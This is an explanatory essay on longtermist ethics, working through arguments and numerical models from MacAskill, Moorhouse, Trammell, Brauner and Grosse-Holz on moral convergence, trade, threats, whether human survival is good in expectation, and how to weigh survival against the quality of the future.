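For example, let f(x) be the natural logarithm of x and g(y) be y/10,000,000, with both amounts in dollars. The next dollar she spends on herself adds about 1/x, and the next dollar she gives away always adds one ten-millionth. She therefore spends her first $10 million on herself and gives away the rest. With $1 million she gives nothing, but with $10 billion she gives 99.9%. If she cared a hundred times less about moral aims, she would keep $1 billion of that $10 billion and give away the other 90%. People in the future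 may be millions of times richer than we are, so even those with only a weak wish to do good could end up devoting most of their resources to it.

### The case against convergence

Moral agreement today is largely about means. Hedonists and preference theorists can work together on health and education now, but they will want different things once everyone is healthy and rich and technology can produce any kind of life.

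Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president reported a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Past moral progress is also weaker evidence that the future will be very good than it looks. We judge the past by modern values, so history seems to have moved in the right direction. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be far more authoritarian, and people might be just as pleased with how their values had developed. Much past progress also depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that. Digital workers could, but their designers might build them never to complain.

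More reflection could increase disagreement. Forethought compares it to two people walking from the same place, who will still be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, and superintelligent advisers would let people do much more, from different starting points and by different methods. Many people might also ignore the results. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that they would spend the money differently after countless years of ethical reflection, but they will probably buy the present anyway.

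Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is meant to work whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, the correct view may well strike most people as alien, so people might learn it and still not act on it. If they don't, people's conclusions depend on their starting points and how they reflect, and there is little reason to expect those conclusions to match. Even two classical utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

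The second half of this argument depends on the claim that very few uses of resources are close to the best. If the best uses are a thousand times better than almost all others, two utilitarians who disagree slightly about pleasure may each consider the other's ideal future nearly worthless. If the best uses are only twice as good, rough agreement about values would be enough for a good future.

Bostrom's idea of a drift towards the best track is least plausible if one person has all the power. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. If learning it would make the dictator want to do good, the dictator could choose never to learn it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* still thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly-great future.

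The argument from quasilinear preferences shows that most resources will go to whatever people never get enough of, which may not be morality. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible. Competition for status can also absorb unlimited wealth. If only one person wants to be the richest in the world, they will stop wanting more once they are, but if many people want this, they will never all be satisfied. Ideological aims can also be unlimited. For example, people might build endless temples to their god.

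Today's billionaires don't behave like the woman in the example. Together they have about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence against the argument. Some billionaires may plan to give more later, and all of them are much poorer than the people the argument is about.

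People might also reach a mostly-great future without aiming at it, much as trade has made the world richer even though most traders only wanted to enrich themselves. But self-interest doesn't give anyone a reason to create happy people who will never benefit them, and it may give people a reason to create miserable digital servants. Even if everyone wanted the best future, an earlier lock-in might prevent them from reaching it.

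### Trade between moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is for a minority to aim at it and make deals with everyone else. Suppose 99% of all resources belong to people who would be almost completely satisfied with a common-sense utopia throughout the Milky Way, and 1% belong to total utilitarians. If each group uses only its own share, the utilitarians achieve about 1% of what they think possible. But they could trade their share of the Milky Way for all of the roughly 20 billion other galaxies, and the majority would then have the whole of the galaxy it cares about.

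Groups can also gain from trade if they value different places or kinds of star system, or if one is more patient or more willing to take risks. Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups' goals. For example, hedonists who care only about bliss and objective list theorists who care mainly about wisdom might create beings that are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI could make such deals easier by finding and enforcing them.

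Trade works much less well between people with linear views, because each side values an extra galaxy as much as the last. Suppose two such groups each control half the galaxies. Without trade, each achieves 0.5 of the value it considers possible. Putting every galaxy to some compromise use benefits both groups only if each considers that use more than half as good as its own favorite. If the best uses are a thousand times better than nearly all others, a compromise might score only 0.001 on each view. People whose views look similar can have the least to offer each other. For example, people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with one another.

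If the correct view is linear, the share of resources its supporters hold before trade matters a great deal. Forethought's rough guess implies that about one person in ten would have approximately linear preferences of some kind, many of them selfish or misguided. If only one person in a thousand is an altruist with linear preferences, these altruists make up 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies and, with equal wealth, would get about 1% of those galaxies. They would also have to agree about what is best.

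### Threats and concentrated power

Threats could destroy much of the value gained through trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer.

Suppose a civilisation uses 95% of its resources perfectly and spends the other 5% on carrying out threats. If that 5% does ten times as much harm as it could have done good, the future has 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 of the best possible value, so it is no longer mostly great. On a bounded view that aggregates goods and bads separately, spending a far smaller share on threats would ruin a very large future.

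The table shows Moorhouse and MacAskill's judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, assuming that nothing else prevents it.

| If the correct moral view is... | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with joint aggregation and moderate weight on bads | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, with joint aggregation and heavy weight on bads | Unlikely | Likely |
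| Bounded, with separate aggregation | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless other views want compatible things | Unlikely, with the same exception |

They say they have not looked into threats in depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. The middle column is therefore particularly tentative.

Trade also requires at least one person in power to hold the right view. If one person in a thousand holds it, ten rulers chosen at random have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while ten thousand would almost certainly include one. A wide distribution of power isn't enough on its own, because a majority could still ban the things a minority values most.

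### MacAskill's estimates of Flourishing

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. After he came across some of the arguments about convergence and trade, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%. He then studied the arguments more closely and lowered the estimate slightly, to between 5% and 10%. Trade probably explains much of the rise, since he and Moorhouse are pessimistic about widespread convergence.

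This is one philosopher's judgement, and nobody can check it against results. It is most useful for ruling out extremes. If trade has a 5% chance of producing a best feasible future, and the other possible futures are worth at least 0 on average, Flourishing is at least 0.05. Anyone who puts Flourishing below 0.01 must be very confident that trade and convergence will both fail, or expect some terrible futures.

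The estimate doesn't show how value is distributed among possible futures. Flourishing would be 0.08 if there were an 8% chance of a best feasible future and a 92% chance of a future with no value, or if we were certain to get a future 8% as valuable as a best feasible one.

The estimate of Flourishing also depends on how we combine moral views. Suppose we have 90% credence in a linear view on which Flourishing is 0.01, and 10% in a bounded view on which it is 0.8. A simple average gives 0.089, within MacAskill's range, and nearly all of it comes from the less credible view. But in taking this average, we assume that the gap in value between extinction and a best feasible future is equally large on both views, an assumption Moorhouse and MacAskill reject. If the gap is 10,000 times as large on the linear view, the combined figure falls to about 0.01.

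Finally, a small chance of a very bad future can greatly change the estimate. A 1% chance of a future worth −5 subtracts 0.05, which equals MacAskill's lower figure.

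## Checking whether human survival is good in expectation

If the chance of that future worth −5 were 3% instead of 1%, and all other futures averaged 0.1, Flourishing would be about −0.05. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point would then lower the expected value of the future by 0.0005. If Flourishing were 0.1, the same increase would raise the expected value by 0.001. Anyone who justifies work against extinction by its expected value therefore has to check whether the future would have positive value on average if humanity survived.

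Many calculations omit this check. In their asteroid example, Greaves and MacAskill assume that future lives would on average be well worth living, and Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assumes that Flourishing is positive.

### The case for a positive sign

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to justify the assumption that human survival is good in expectation. They assume the total view of population ethics. Nearly all the beings we should expect to exist live in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, so they treat the value of survival as roughly the value of settling space.

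Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining that humanity spreads to other planets much as it is now. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in misery, and for every human being there are at least a hundred million insects and spiders, many of which die young and painfully. Whether the total is positive depends on how much an insect counts. In their model, spreading life is good if we weight animals by their number of neurons and bad if we weight them by the square root of that number. A person with a million times as many neurons as an insect counts a million times as much under the first weighting, but only a thousand times as much under the second. They conclude that extrapolating from the present doesn't settle whether the total is positive or negative.

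They put more trust in an argument about what powerful agents will want. Future people will know more than we do and have more time to think, so their values may move towards the ones we would reach after careful reflection. If values drift at random instead, powerful agents will probably want things we don't care about, because very few possible values are the exact opposite of ours. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would not be trying to make anyone suffer.

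Future agents could still cause harm as a side effect. People created factory farms because they wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer, and future agents might treat sentient digital workers with the same indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect deliberate effects to outweigh such side effects, because a mind designed for bliss would produce far more happiness from the same resources than a mind designed for a task would produce suffering. They also guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims like ours as on opposite aims.

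Suppose a civilisation spends 2 of every 100 units of resources on creating happiness, 0.05 on creating suffering on purpose, and 30 on digital workers whose lives are slightly bad. If a unit spent deliberately creates 1,000 times as much happiness or suffering as a unit spent on workers creates suffering, the total is 2,000 − 50 − 30 = 1,920. If it creates only ten times as much, the total is 20 − 0.5 − 30 = −10.5. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on something like Extremity of the Best, a claim about efficient uses of resources that Forethought is agnostic about. It also depends on not giving suffering far more weight than happiness, since a weight of 25 to 1 brings the total down to zero even in the favourable case.

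Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling space looks bad on views that give much more importance to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. They think it looks good on a majority of other views concerned with welfare, though not an overwhelming majority.

### Objections to the optimistic case

Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering can accept all these predictions and still consider the future bad, because even a kind civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would probably contain some extreme suffering.

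Other objections don't depend on such a strict view. Even if future people are wiser than we are, the future may not be good overall. The civilisations that last longest and spread furthest will tend to be those that value existing and spreading, whether or not the resulting lives go well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that competition favours patience rather than selfishness, because a patient altruist also has reason to gather resources and resist rivals. But patient agents need not be kind, since an immortal dictator or an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could also plan for the next million years.

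Critics also argue that good futures are harder to achieve than bad ones. Many people think a very good future needs happiness, freedom, variety and much else together, whereas intense pain is bad on its own. Suppose one future in twenty has everything it needs and is worth 1, while the other nineteen contain enough neglected suffering to be worth −0.1 each. The average is 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045. However, the flawed futures would probably contain plenty of simple happiness too. If that happiness raises their value to −0.05 each, the average is slightly above zero.

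The effect on wild animals is just as hard to judge. If most wild animals have bad lives, humanity may have prevented a great deal of suffering by taking over their habitats, and people might one day learn to improve the lives of those that remain. But many environmentalists would oppose such large-scale interference with nature, and people who settle other planets might take wildlife with them. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets, each with as many wild animals as Earth has now, would add another Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation.

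Defenders of survival can reply that these side effects hardly matter, because most of the value and disvalue lies in extreme futures where powerful agents produce it deliberately. Hardly anyone wants as much suffering as possible, although some agents might create it to carry out threats. If this reply is right, whether survival is good in expectation depends mainly on how often people will try to do good on a vast scale and how often they will do comparable harm. Nobody has measured either, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves call the ratio of 40 to 1 a wild guess.

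### Leaving the decision to later generations

A person who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, so that better-informed people can decide. Extinction is irreversible, while survivors could later choose not to settle space, or even to let humanity die out. Bostrom and MacAskill have both argued that survival has this option value, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more.

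An option is useful only if somebody will use it well. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, points out that to change course, a future society would have to recognise that its future was bad, want to change it, agree on what to do and have the power to do it. But a society that wise, altruistic and well coordinated would probably have a good future anyway. The worst futures are likely to have rulers who don't care about their victims, or competing groups that nobody can restrain. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same objection about dystopias, whose inhabitants would probably lack the ability or the motivation to reflect and stop.

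Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, and illustrate the problem with some made-up values for settling space:

| | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| A balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good people who discovered that the suffering-focused view was right would choose not to settle space, which changes −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. If indifferent people also chose not to settle space whenever doing so was bad, the average would be 25. The option not to settle therefore adds 2.5 of the 28.75 units it would add if it were perfectly reliable.

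In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option's value at 0.07 when they are 90% confident that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, being able to cancel every bad future would be worth about 0.22.

Option value is higher if our doubts are mainly about ethics. If we trust future people but can't decide how much suffering matters, we have good reason to let them work it out. We have almost no reason to do so if we fear they will be cruel or indifferent. Even well-meaning people would have to stop every group that wanted to settle space, since any one group could start on its own. The option can also be harmful, because a few powerful people might use it to end a future that was going well.

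### When the worst futures are far worse than the best are good

The sign of the expected value also depends on how far the value scale extends below zero. In the table, we assume that survival leads either to the worst feasible future or to a best feasible future, worth 1. This assumption is as generous as possible about every outcome except the worst.

| Value of the worst future | Chance of it that makes survival no better than extinction |
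|---|---|
| −1 | 50% |
| −10 | About 9% |
| −10,000 | About 0.01% |
| −10²² | About 1 in 10²² |

The last row follows from the view that goodness has an upper limit, which a common-sense utopia around one star nearly reaches, while badness has no limit. If someone used all roughly 10²² reachable star systems to create as much suffering as possible, each system might contain at least as much bad as the utopia contains good. The worst future would then be at least 10²² times as bad as the best future is good.

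If p is the chance of that future, the expected value of survival is at most (1 − p) − 10²²p, which is negative once p exceeds about 1 in 10²². If p is one in a billion billion, this bound is about −10,000. Forethought infers that, on this view, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. It presents this as a problem for people who defend Maxipok with an upper limit on value, since Maxipok recommends the opposite.

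It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the chance is smaller than 1 in 10²². Defenders of survival who accept this scale would do better to question the assumption that extinction is worth 0, because another civilisation might create the same horrors in our absence. Otherwise they must reject the scale. They could put a lower limit on badness, which Forethought finds very implausible. Or they could let goodness keep growing with resources too, which makes the worst future roughly as bad as the best is good if happiness and suffering count equally. Whether survival is good in expectation then depends on which extreme is more likely, rather than on whether the worst is possible at all.

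### If we know nothing about the far future's value

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers the possibility that nobody can tell whether the distant future will be good or bad. Forecasts of politics and the economy become unreliable within about ten years, and even projections of population and climate rarely go beyond 80 to 130 years. Philip Tetlock, who studied expert forecasts for twenty years, found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. Yet calculations of the value of survival assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

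The paper distinguishes strong from weak axiological cluelessness. The strong version is the view that we are completely ignorant of the far future's net value, so every possible utopia has an equally likely dystopia. These cancel out, and the far future's expected value is zero. The weak version is the view that we know something about the far future's value, but so little that our decisions should take the uncertainty into account.

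To see what difference this makes, the paper returns to a 2017 calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion on healthcare infrastructure around the world to cut the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes this century by one hundredth of its current level. The cost per year of life saved is

C/(N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N is the expected number of such catastrophes this century, L is the number of years of life each would destroy, and R is the proportional cut in the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L at 10¹⁶. On all but one of their estimates of N, the project costs less than $100 per year of life, which is the approximate cost at the health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

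Under strong axiological cluelessness, only people alive now count towards L. If each of eight billion people loses 50 years, L is 4 × 10¹¹, so the project saves 1/25,000 as many years of life for the same money and beats the health charities on only one of the estimates.

This result reverses if good futures are even very slightly more likely than bad ones. According to the paper, the project beats the charities on most of the estimates if there is a 50.1% chance that the years of life it saves are good on balance. Even a thousandth of 10¹⁶ years is 10¹³ years, which is 25 times the total that people alive today would lose. If the future population were much smaller, the chance of a good future would have to be higher.

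There is a stronger case for great uncertainty about the long-run future than for complete ignorance. Nobody can forecast the economy of the year 3000, but it doesn't follow that a utopia and an equally extreme dystopia are equally likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that more people try to create happiness than suffering, which is a reason to expect good futures to be more likely, even though we can't use it to predict particular events. If we do assign equal probabilities, the expected value is zero only if the good and bad futures are equally far from zero. On a scale that gives suffering more weight, the expected value is negative.

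The paper concludes that, if the far future's expected value is zero or less, reducing s-risks is the only kind of existential risk reduction that remains astronomically important. Being confident that work on s-risks will improve the world a thousand years from now also requires some knowledge of what that world will be like.

### What would take humanity's place

We have so far valued extinction at 0, which assumes that nothing good or bad would happen without us. But other animals on Earth would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve a civilisation, and aliens might settle the region of space that humanity would have used. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that other life on Earth would develop a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* were the only species to die out. It also thinks there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody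 from Earth did.

For aliens, Forethought works out how this changes Flourishing. Let f be the expected value of the future before we consider aliens, f* the value of a best feasible future, and A the share of our resources that aliens would use in our absence. Forethought assumes that:

- if we meet, we and the aliens split the resources that both would otherwise have used evenly;
- we and they put resources to equally valuable uses on average;
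- value is linear in resources.

By existing, we then take half of A away from the aliens, who would have produced fA/2 with it. Forethought subtracts this loss from both the expected future and the best feasible one:

F = (f − fA/2)/(f* − fA/2)

With f = 0.1, f* = 1 and A = 0.5, this gives 0.075/0.975, so Flourishing falls from 10% to about 7.7%.

The formula seems to omit that if we split the contested resources, we also lose half of them. With that loss included, our existence adds 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05, half of what it would add in an empty universe. A best feasible future adds 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.725, so Flourishing is about 6.9%.

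*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that if humanity went extinct, other spacefaring civilisations would take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used. How far this weakens the case for preventing extinction depends on how well they would use those resources compared with humanity.

For pessimists, the possibility that aliens would replace us instead strengthens the case for survival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the values we would hold after reflection probably depend partly on human biology and culture, so we should expect to like an alien civilisation's choices less than those of our own descendants. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement of space at −10, and there is an even chance that aliens will settle the same region if we don't. If the aliens would be just as bad as us, extinction is worth −5, so survival is still worse.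 If they would be three times as bad, extinction is worth −15, so survival is better. It is hard to say whether aliens would be that much worse, because we know of only one technological species.

An AI that killed everyone could also settle space. Greaves and MacAskill note that AI safety work may be valuable even if the future is bad on average, because in such scenarios a long-lasting civilisation would exist whether or not humans survived, and the work could make it better.

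Humanity might also help beings that already exist elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about, and that future altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad there, or 5% in expectation. Altruists would spend 40 units for every unit that other agents spend on creating bad things, and 2 of those 40 would go to removing bad things that already exist. Survival would then reduce the total amount of bad. But if altruists spent only ten times as much as those other agents, they would spend half a unit on removing existing bad things for each unit spent on creating new ones. Spending on removal and creation would be equal at a ratio of 20 to 1.

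### What to do if the sign is in doubt

Even someone who doubts that survival is good in itself may support much of the work to prevent extinction. Pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. The survivors might develop dangerous technology in an arms race or end up with crueller values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half as much long-term impact as preventing extinction. They also expect work against extinction to promote peace and international cooperation. Partly for these reasons, they call work against extinction risks other than AI "robustly positive" in expectation.

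Critics reply that people who want peace and cooperation can work on them directly. They recommend improving the quality of the future or reducing s-risks instead of trying to make a future of uncertain value more likely. This could mean protecting digital minds from abuse, preventing a permanent dictatorship, or designing AI systems that are less likely to carry out threats. Such work can be worthwhile whether the future is good or bad on average.

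None of this justifies raising the risk of extinction. If we don't know whether human survival is good or bad in expectation, causing extinction might destroy an enormously good future, and nobody could correct the mistake. An attempt would also be much more likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors than to cause extinction, and even most pessimists have reason to fear such a catastrophe. If the attempt succeeded, another civilisation might still take humanity's place.

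It would also mean killing people who are alive now, against their will. As with the gamble on a best feasible future, an estimate of expected value gives nobody the right to do that. Anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should give great weight to the many moral views that forbid it. Even threatening it would make it harder for people who care about suffering to win trust and cooperate with others.

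Suffering-focused writers have drawn the same practical conclusion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote David Pearce, who doubts that contemplating the destruction of civilisation is ethically fruitful and thinks that only humans or their successors could end the cruelties of nature. They also quote Brian Tomasik, who no longer supports reducing extinction risks other than those from advanced AI, but advises people who aim only to reduce suffering to choose projects that more clearly do so.

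## Comparing survival with the quality of the future

If human survival is good in expectation, we can raise the expected value of the future by making survival more likely or by making the future better if humanity survives. People who work on the long-run future have mostly concentrated on survival. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell argue that improving the future deserves comparable priority. Their argument rests on a model that multiplies Surviving (S) by Flourishing (F).

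### The two-factor model

Consider the value of everything that happens after 2100. Humanity either survives this century or it doesn't, so

EV = S × (expected value if it survives) + (1 − S) × (expected value if it doesn't)

By definition, the future has near-zero value if humanity doesn't survive, so we can drop the second term.

Humanity could also survive this century and die out in a later one. Let L be the probability that it lasts through the later centuries, say for another billion years, if it survives this one. A future that ends early is worth almost nothing compared with one that lasts that long, so nearly all the expected value comes from futures in which humanity survives both periods. If F is the average value of those futures, then

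EV ≈ S × L × F

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now changes L. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same amount and can't affect which option is best, which leaves

EV ≈ S × F

The model leaves out everything before 2100, including the deaths a catastrophe would cause among people alive now. It also assumes that F is positive and requires a cut-off for "near-zero", which MacAskill and Trammell set at within 0.001 of zero. On the unbounded view that gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, an event this century that permanently confined humanity to such a society would therefore count as a failure to survive.

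MacAskill illustrates the model with an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, which are close to his own estimates. The expected value of the future is then 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise S to 1 and the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as a best feasible one would raise F to 1 and the expected value to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

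Nobody expects to solve either problem completely, but the ratio is the same if we solve an equal fraction of each. Closing 1% of the gap between S and 1 adds 0.0002, and doing the same for F adds 0.0072. If we compare equal steps instead, an extra percentage point of S adds 0.001 and one of F adds 0.008, so the ratio is only 8. Forethought prefers to compare equal fractions, which makes Flourishing look more important partly because 1% of its wider gap is a bigger step.

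In general, the ratio for equal fractions is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), and the ratio for equal steps is S/F.

| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio for equal fractions | Ratio for equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
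| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

MacAskill and Trammell consider everything from the first row to the fourth reasonable, and put the ratio for equal fractions at roughly 100.

A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) objected that survival is nowhere near its ceiling, because nobody who examines AI alignment in detail can put the chance of disaster below 10%. But the argument only needs survival to be nearer its ceiling than quality is, and both ratios are above 1 whenever S is greater than F. MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. If F is 0.1, it fails for those who put the chance of survival below 10%. Greg Colbourn comes close to this in an online debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025),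 where he estimates a roughly 90% chance that misaligned AI will wipe out the biosphere this century unless governments enforce a moratorium.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Many actions change both factors. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts:

EV(x) − EV(b) = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action, and b is a baseline in which we waste the time or money instead. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe in each case, and Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future if we avoid it. (P and K correspond to S and F.) The first part, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second part, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if we avoid catastrophe.

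Suppose advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth, and the chance that this happens this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If we measure value in units of the future without a world government, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95, while Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. The two parts are:

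- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The world government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04, even though it eliminates the risk of extinction. It would be worth forming only if that risk were above 5%.

When an action changes both factors a lot, the division between existential and trajectory impact is partly a matter of convention. If S rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and F from 0.1 to 0.2, expected value rises by 0.12. Under the formula, 0.04 of this is existential impact and 0.08 is trajectory impact. We could just as well value the extra survival at the new F and the better quality at the old S, which would swap the two figures.

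### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of minimising the risk of existential catastrophe, recommends the world government. MacAskill and Assadi turn the rule into a testable claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action near-best overall must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, any action with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

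Dichotomy would support this claim. Suppose every future we could bring about is worth either less than 0.001 or more than 0.99, and the chance of a good one is 0.8. Raising every good future to 1 would add at most 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to expected value. Turning every bad future into a good one would add about 0.2. If people can reduce the risk of a bad future, the best actions will nearly always be those that do so.

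There are three main reasons to believe in Dichotomy: good enough civilisations might drift towards the best track, value might have a low upper limit, or the best uses of resources might be vastly better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi find all three inadequate and add two objections that apply whichever reason is given.

One objection is that different groups may divide up the resources, so the future's value could fall anywhere between the two clusters. Even if the best use of a galaxy is a thousand times better than the rest, the future is worth about 0.3 if the groups that choose that use hold 30% of the galaxies, and about 0.6 if they hold 60%. Giving people with better values slightly more influence before anyone settles space could then slightly improve the whole future, even if it didn't prevent an existential catastrophe.

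Dividing resources among very many groups could instead make surviving futures more alike. If a thousand groups have equal shares and each has an independent 10% chance of choosing the best use, about 95% of surviving futures will be worth between 0.08 and 0.12. Futures would then cluster near 0 and near 0.1. But this wouldn't be enough to justify Maxipok, because raising each group's chance from 10% to 11% would move the upper cluster, and Dichotomy requires that no action can do that.

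The other objection is that we should be uncertain about the theories that support Dichotomy. Suppose we give even odds to two theories. On the first, the future has a 20% chance of being worth 0 and an 80% chance of being worth 1. On the second, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaging the two gives a 40% chance of a value between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with no chance on the first theory alone.

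MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick. If the best futures are worth a thousand times as much on the first theory as on the second, the result still depends almost entirely on the first theory. Whether they are worth that much more depends on how we put different moral theories on a common scale. No standard method makes the best futures better on a view with a reasonably low upper limit on value than on an unbounded view. Some methods make them better if the best uses of resources are vastly better than others, but those methods seem to lead to fanaticism. One might also argue that if civilisations don't drift towards the best, there are no objective moral truths, so less is at stake. MacAskill and Assadi reply that even if such truths exist, powerful people might learn them and not care.

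People who favor Maxipok as a heuristic can accept most of this. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and wrote that existential risk would be a less useful concept if futures varied continuously in value. A rule of thumb should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule they could realistically adopt, so a single wrong answer doesn't refute it. Maxipok has the advantage that governments with opposing ideals can agree not to end the world, while they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent.

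A weaker form of Dichotomy may also be enough to support Maxipok as a heuristic. Perhaps most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures destroy more than nine-tenths of the possible value. They would then be existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. A world government that permanently reduces the value of the future by 5% would be a rare exception.

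MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who take a long-term view should work on every "grand challenge", meaning any event where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This would include decisions about world government, digital rights and the ownership of space. They make a good case that Maxipok overlooks some valuable actions. It is less clear whether people who looked for those actions would choose well more often than people who only tried to prevent catastrophes.

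### Which worlds need saving

Removing all risk gains 0.02 only if the worlds we save would be as good as the ones that survive anyway. The saved worlds may be much worse, because a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways too.

MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Before we know which state we are in, the expected value of F is 10% and the risk is 20%.

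Out of 100 such worlds, catastrophe strikes one of the 50 that are well run and 19 of the 50 that are badly run. If we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that we are in a badly run world. The expected F of the world we saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Removing all the risk would therefore add only 0.2 × 0.019 = 0.0038, about a fifth of what we first calculated. Worlds that survive without our help have an expected F of about 12%, because most of them are well run. MacAskill and Trammell know of no strong argument that worlds where we succeed in raising F are especially likely to have a low S.

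Trammell (2018) first raised this problem in *Which World Gets Saved* by contrasting asteroids with nuclear war. Violence might keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace, or human anger might keep producing wars and mass torture. Suppose these futures are equally likely, and the peaceful one is worth 0.5 and the violent one −0.3. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either world, so deflecting one saves a future worth 0.1 on average. But if nuclear war would destroy 10% of violent worlds and only 1% of peaceful ones, the average future saved by preventing it is worth about −0.23.

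That conclusion relies on strong assumptions about human nature. If a nuclear war would have started by accident, the fact that it had to be prevented is weak evidence about how violent people are. Even a deliberate attack may be better evidence about one leader's circumstances than about how people will behave in a thousand years. If the risk were 5% in both worlds, a future saved from nuclear war would be worth 0.1 on average, the same as one saved from an asteroid.

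Some conditions that make the future more dangerous might also make it better. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that competition between companies, scientists and countries increases the risk from AI but has also produced much of human progress. A single world power might be safer but lead to a worse future. MacAskill doubts that the past success of competition is much evidence about a world with advanced AI, where free societies may no longer have an advantage in science and economic growth, though he feels torn about whether power should be centralised.

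Other readers said that their estimates of risk depend mostly on technical questions, such as how hard it is to align AI, which have little to do with how good a society would become. MacAskill replied that a successful rescue is also evidence about the society. If our own work made the difference, the problem was solvable but nobody else was going to solve it in time, whereas a well-run world would probably have solved it without us.

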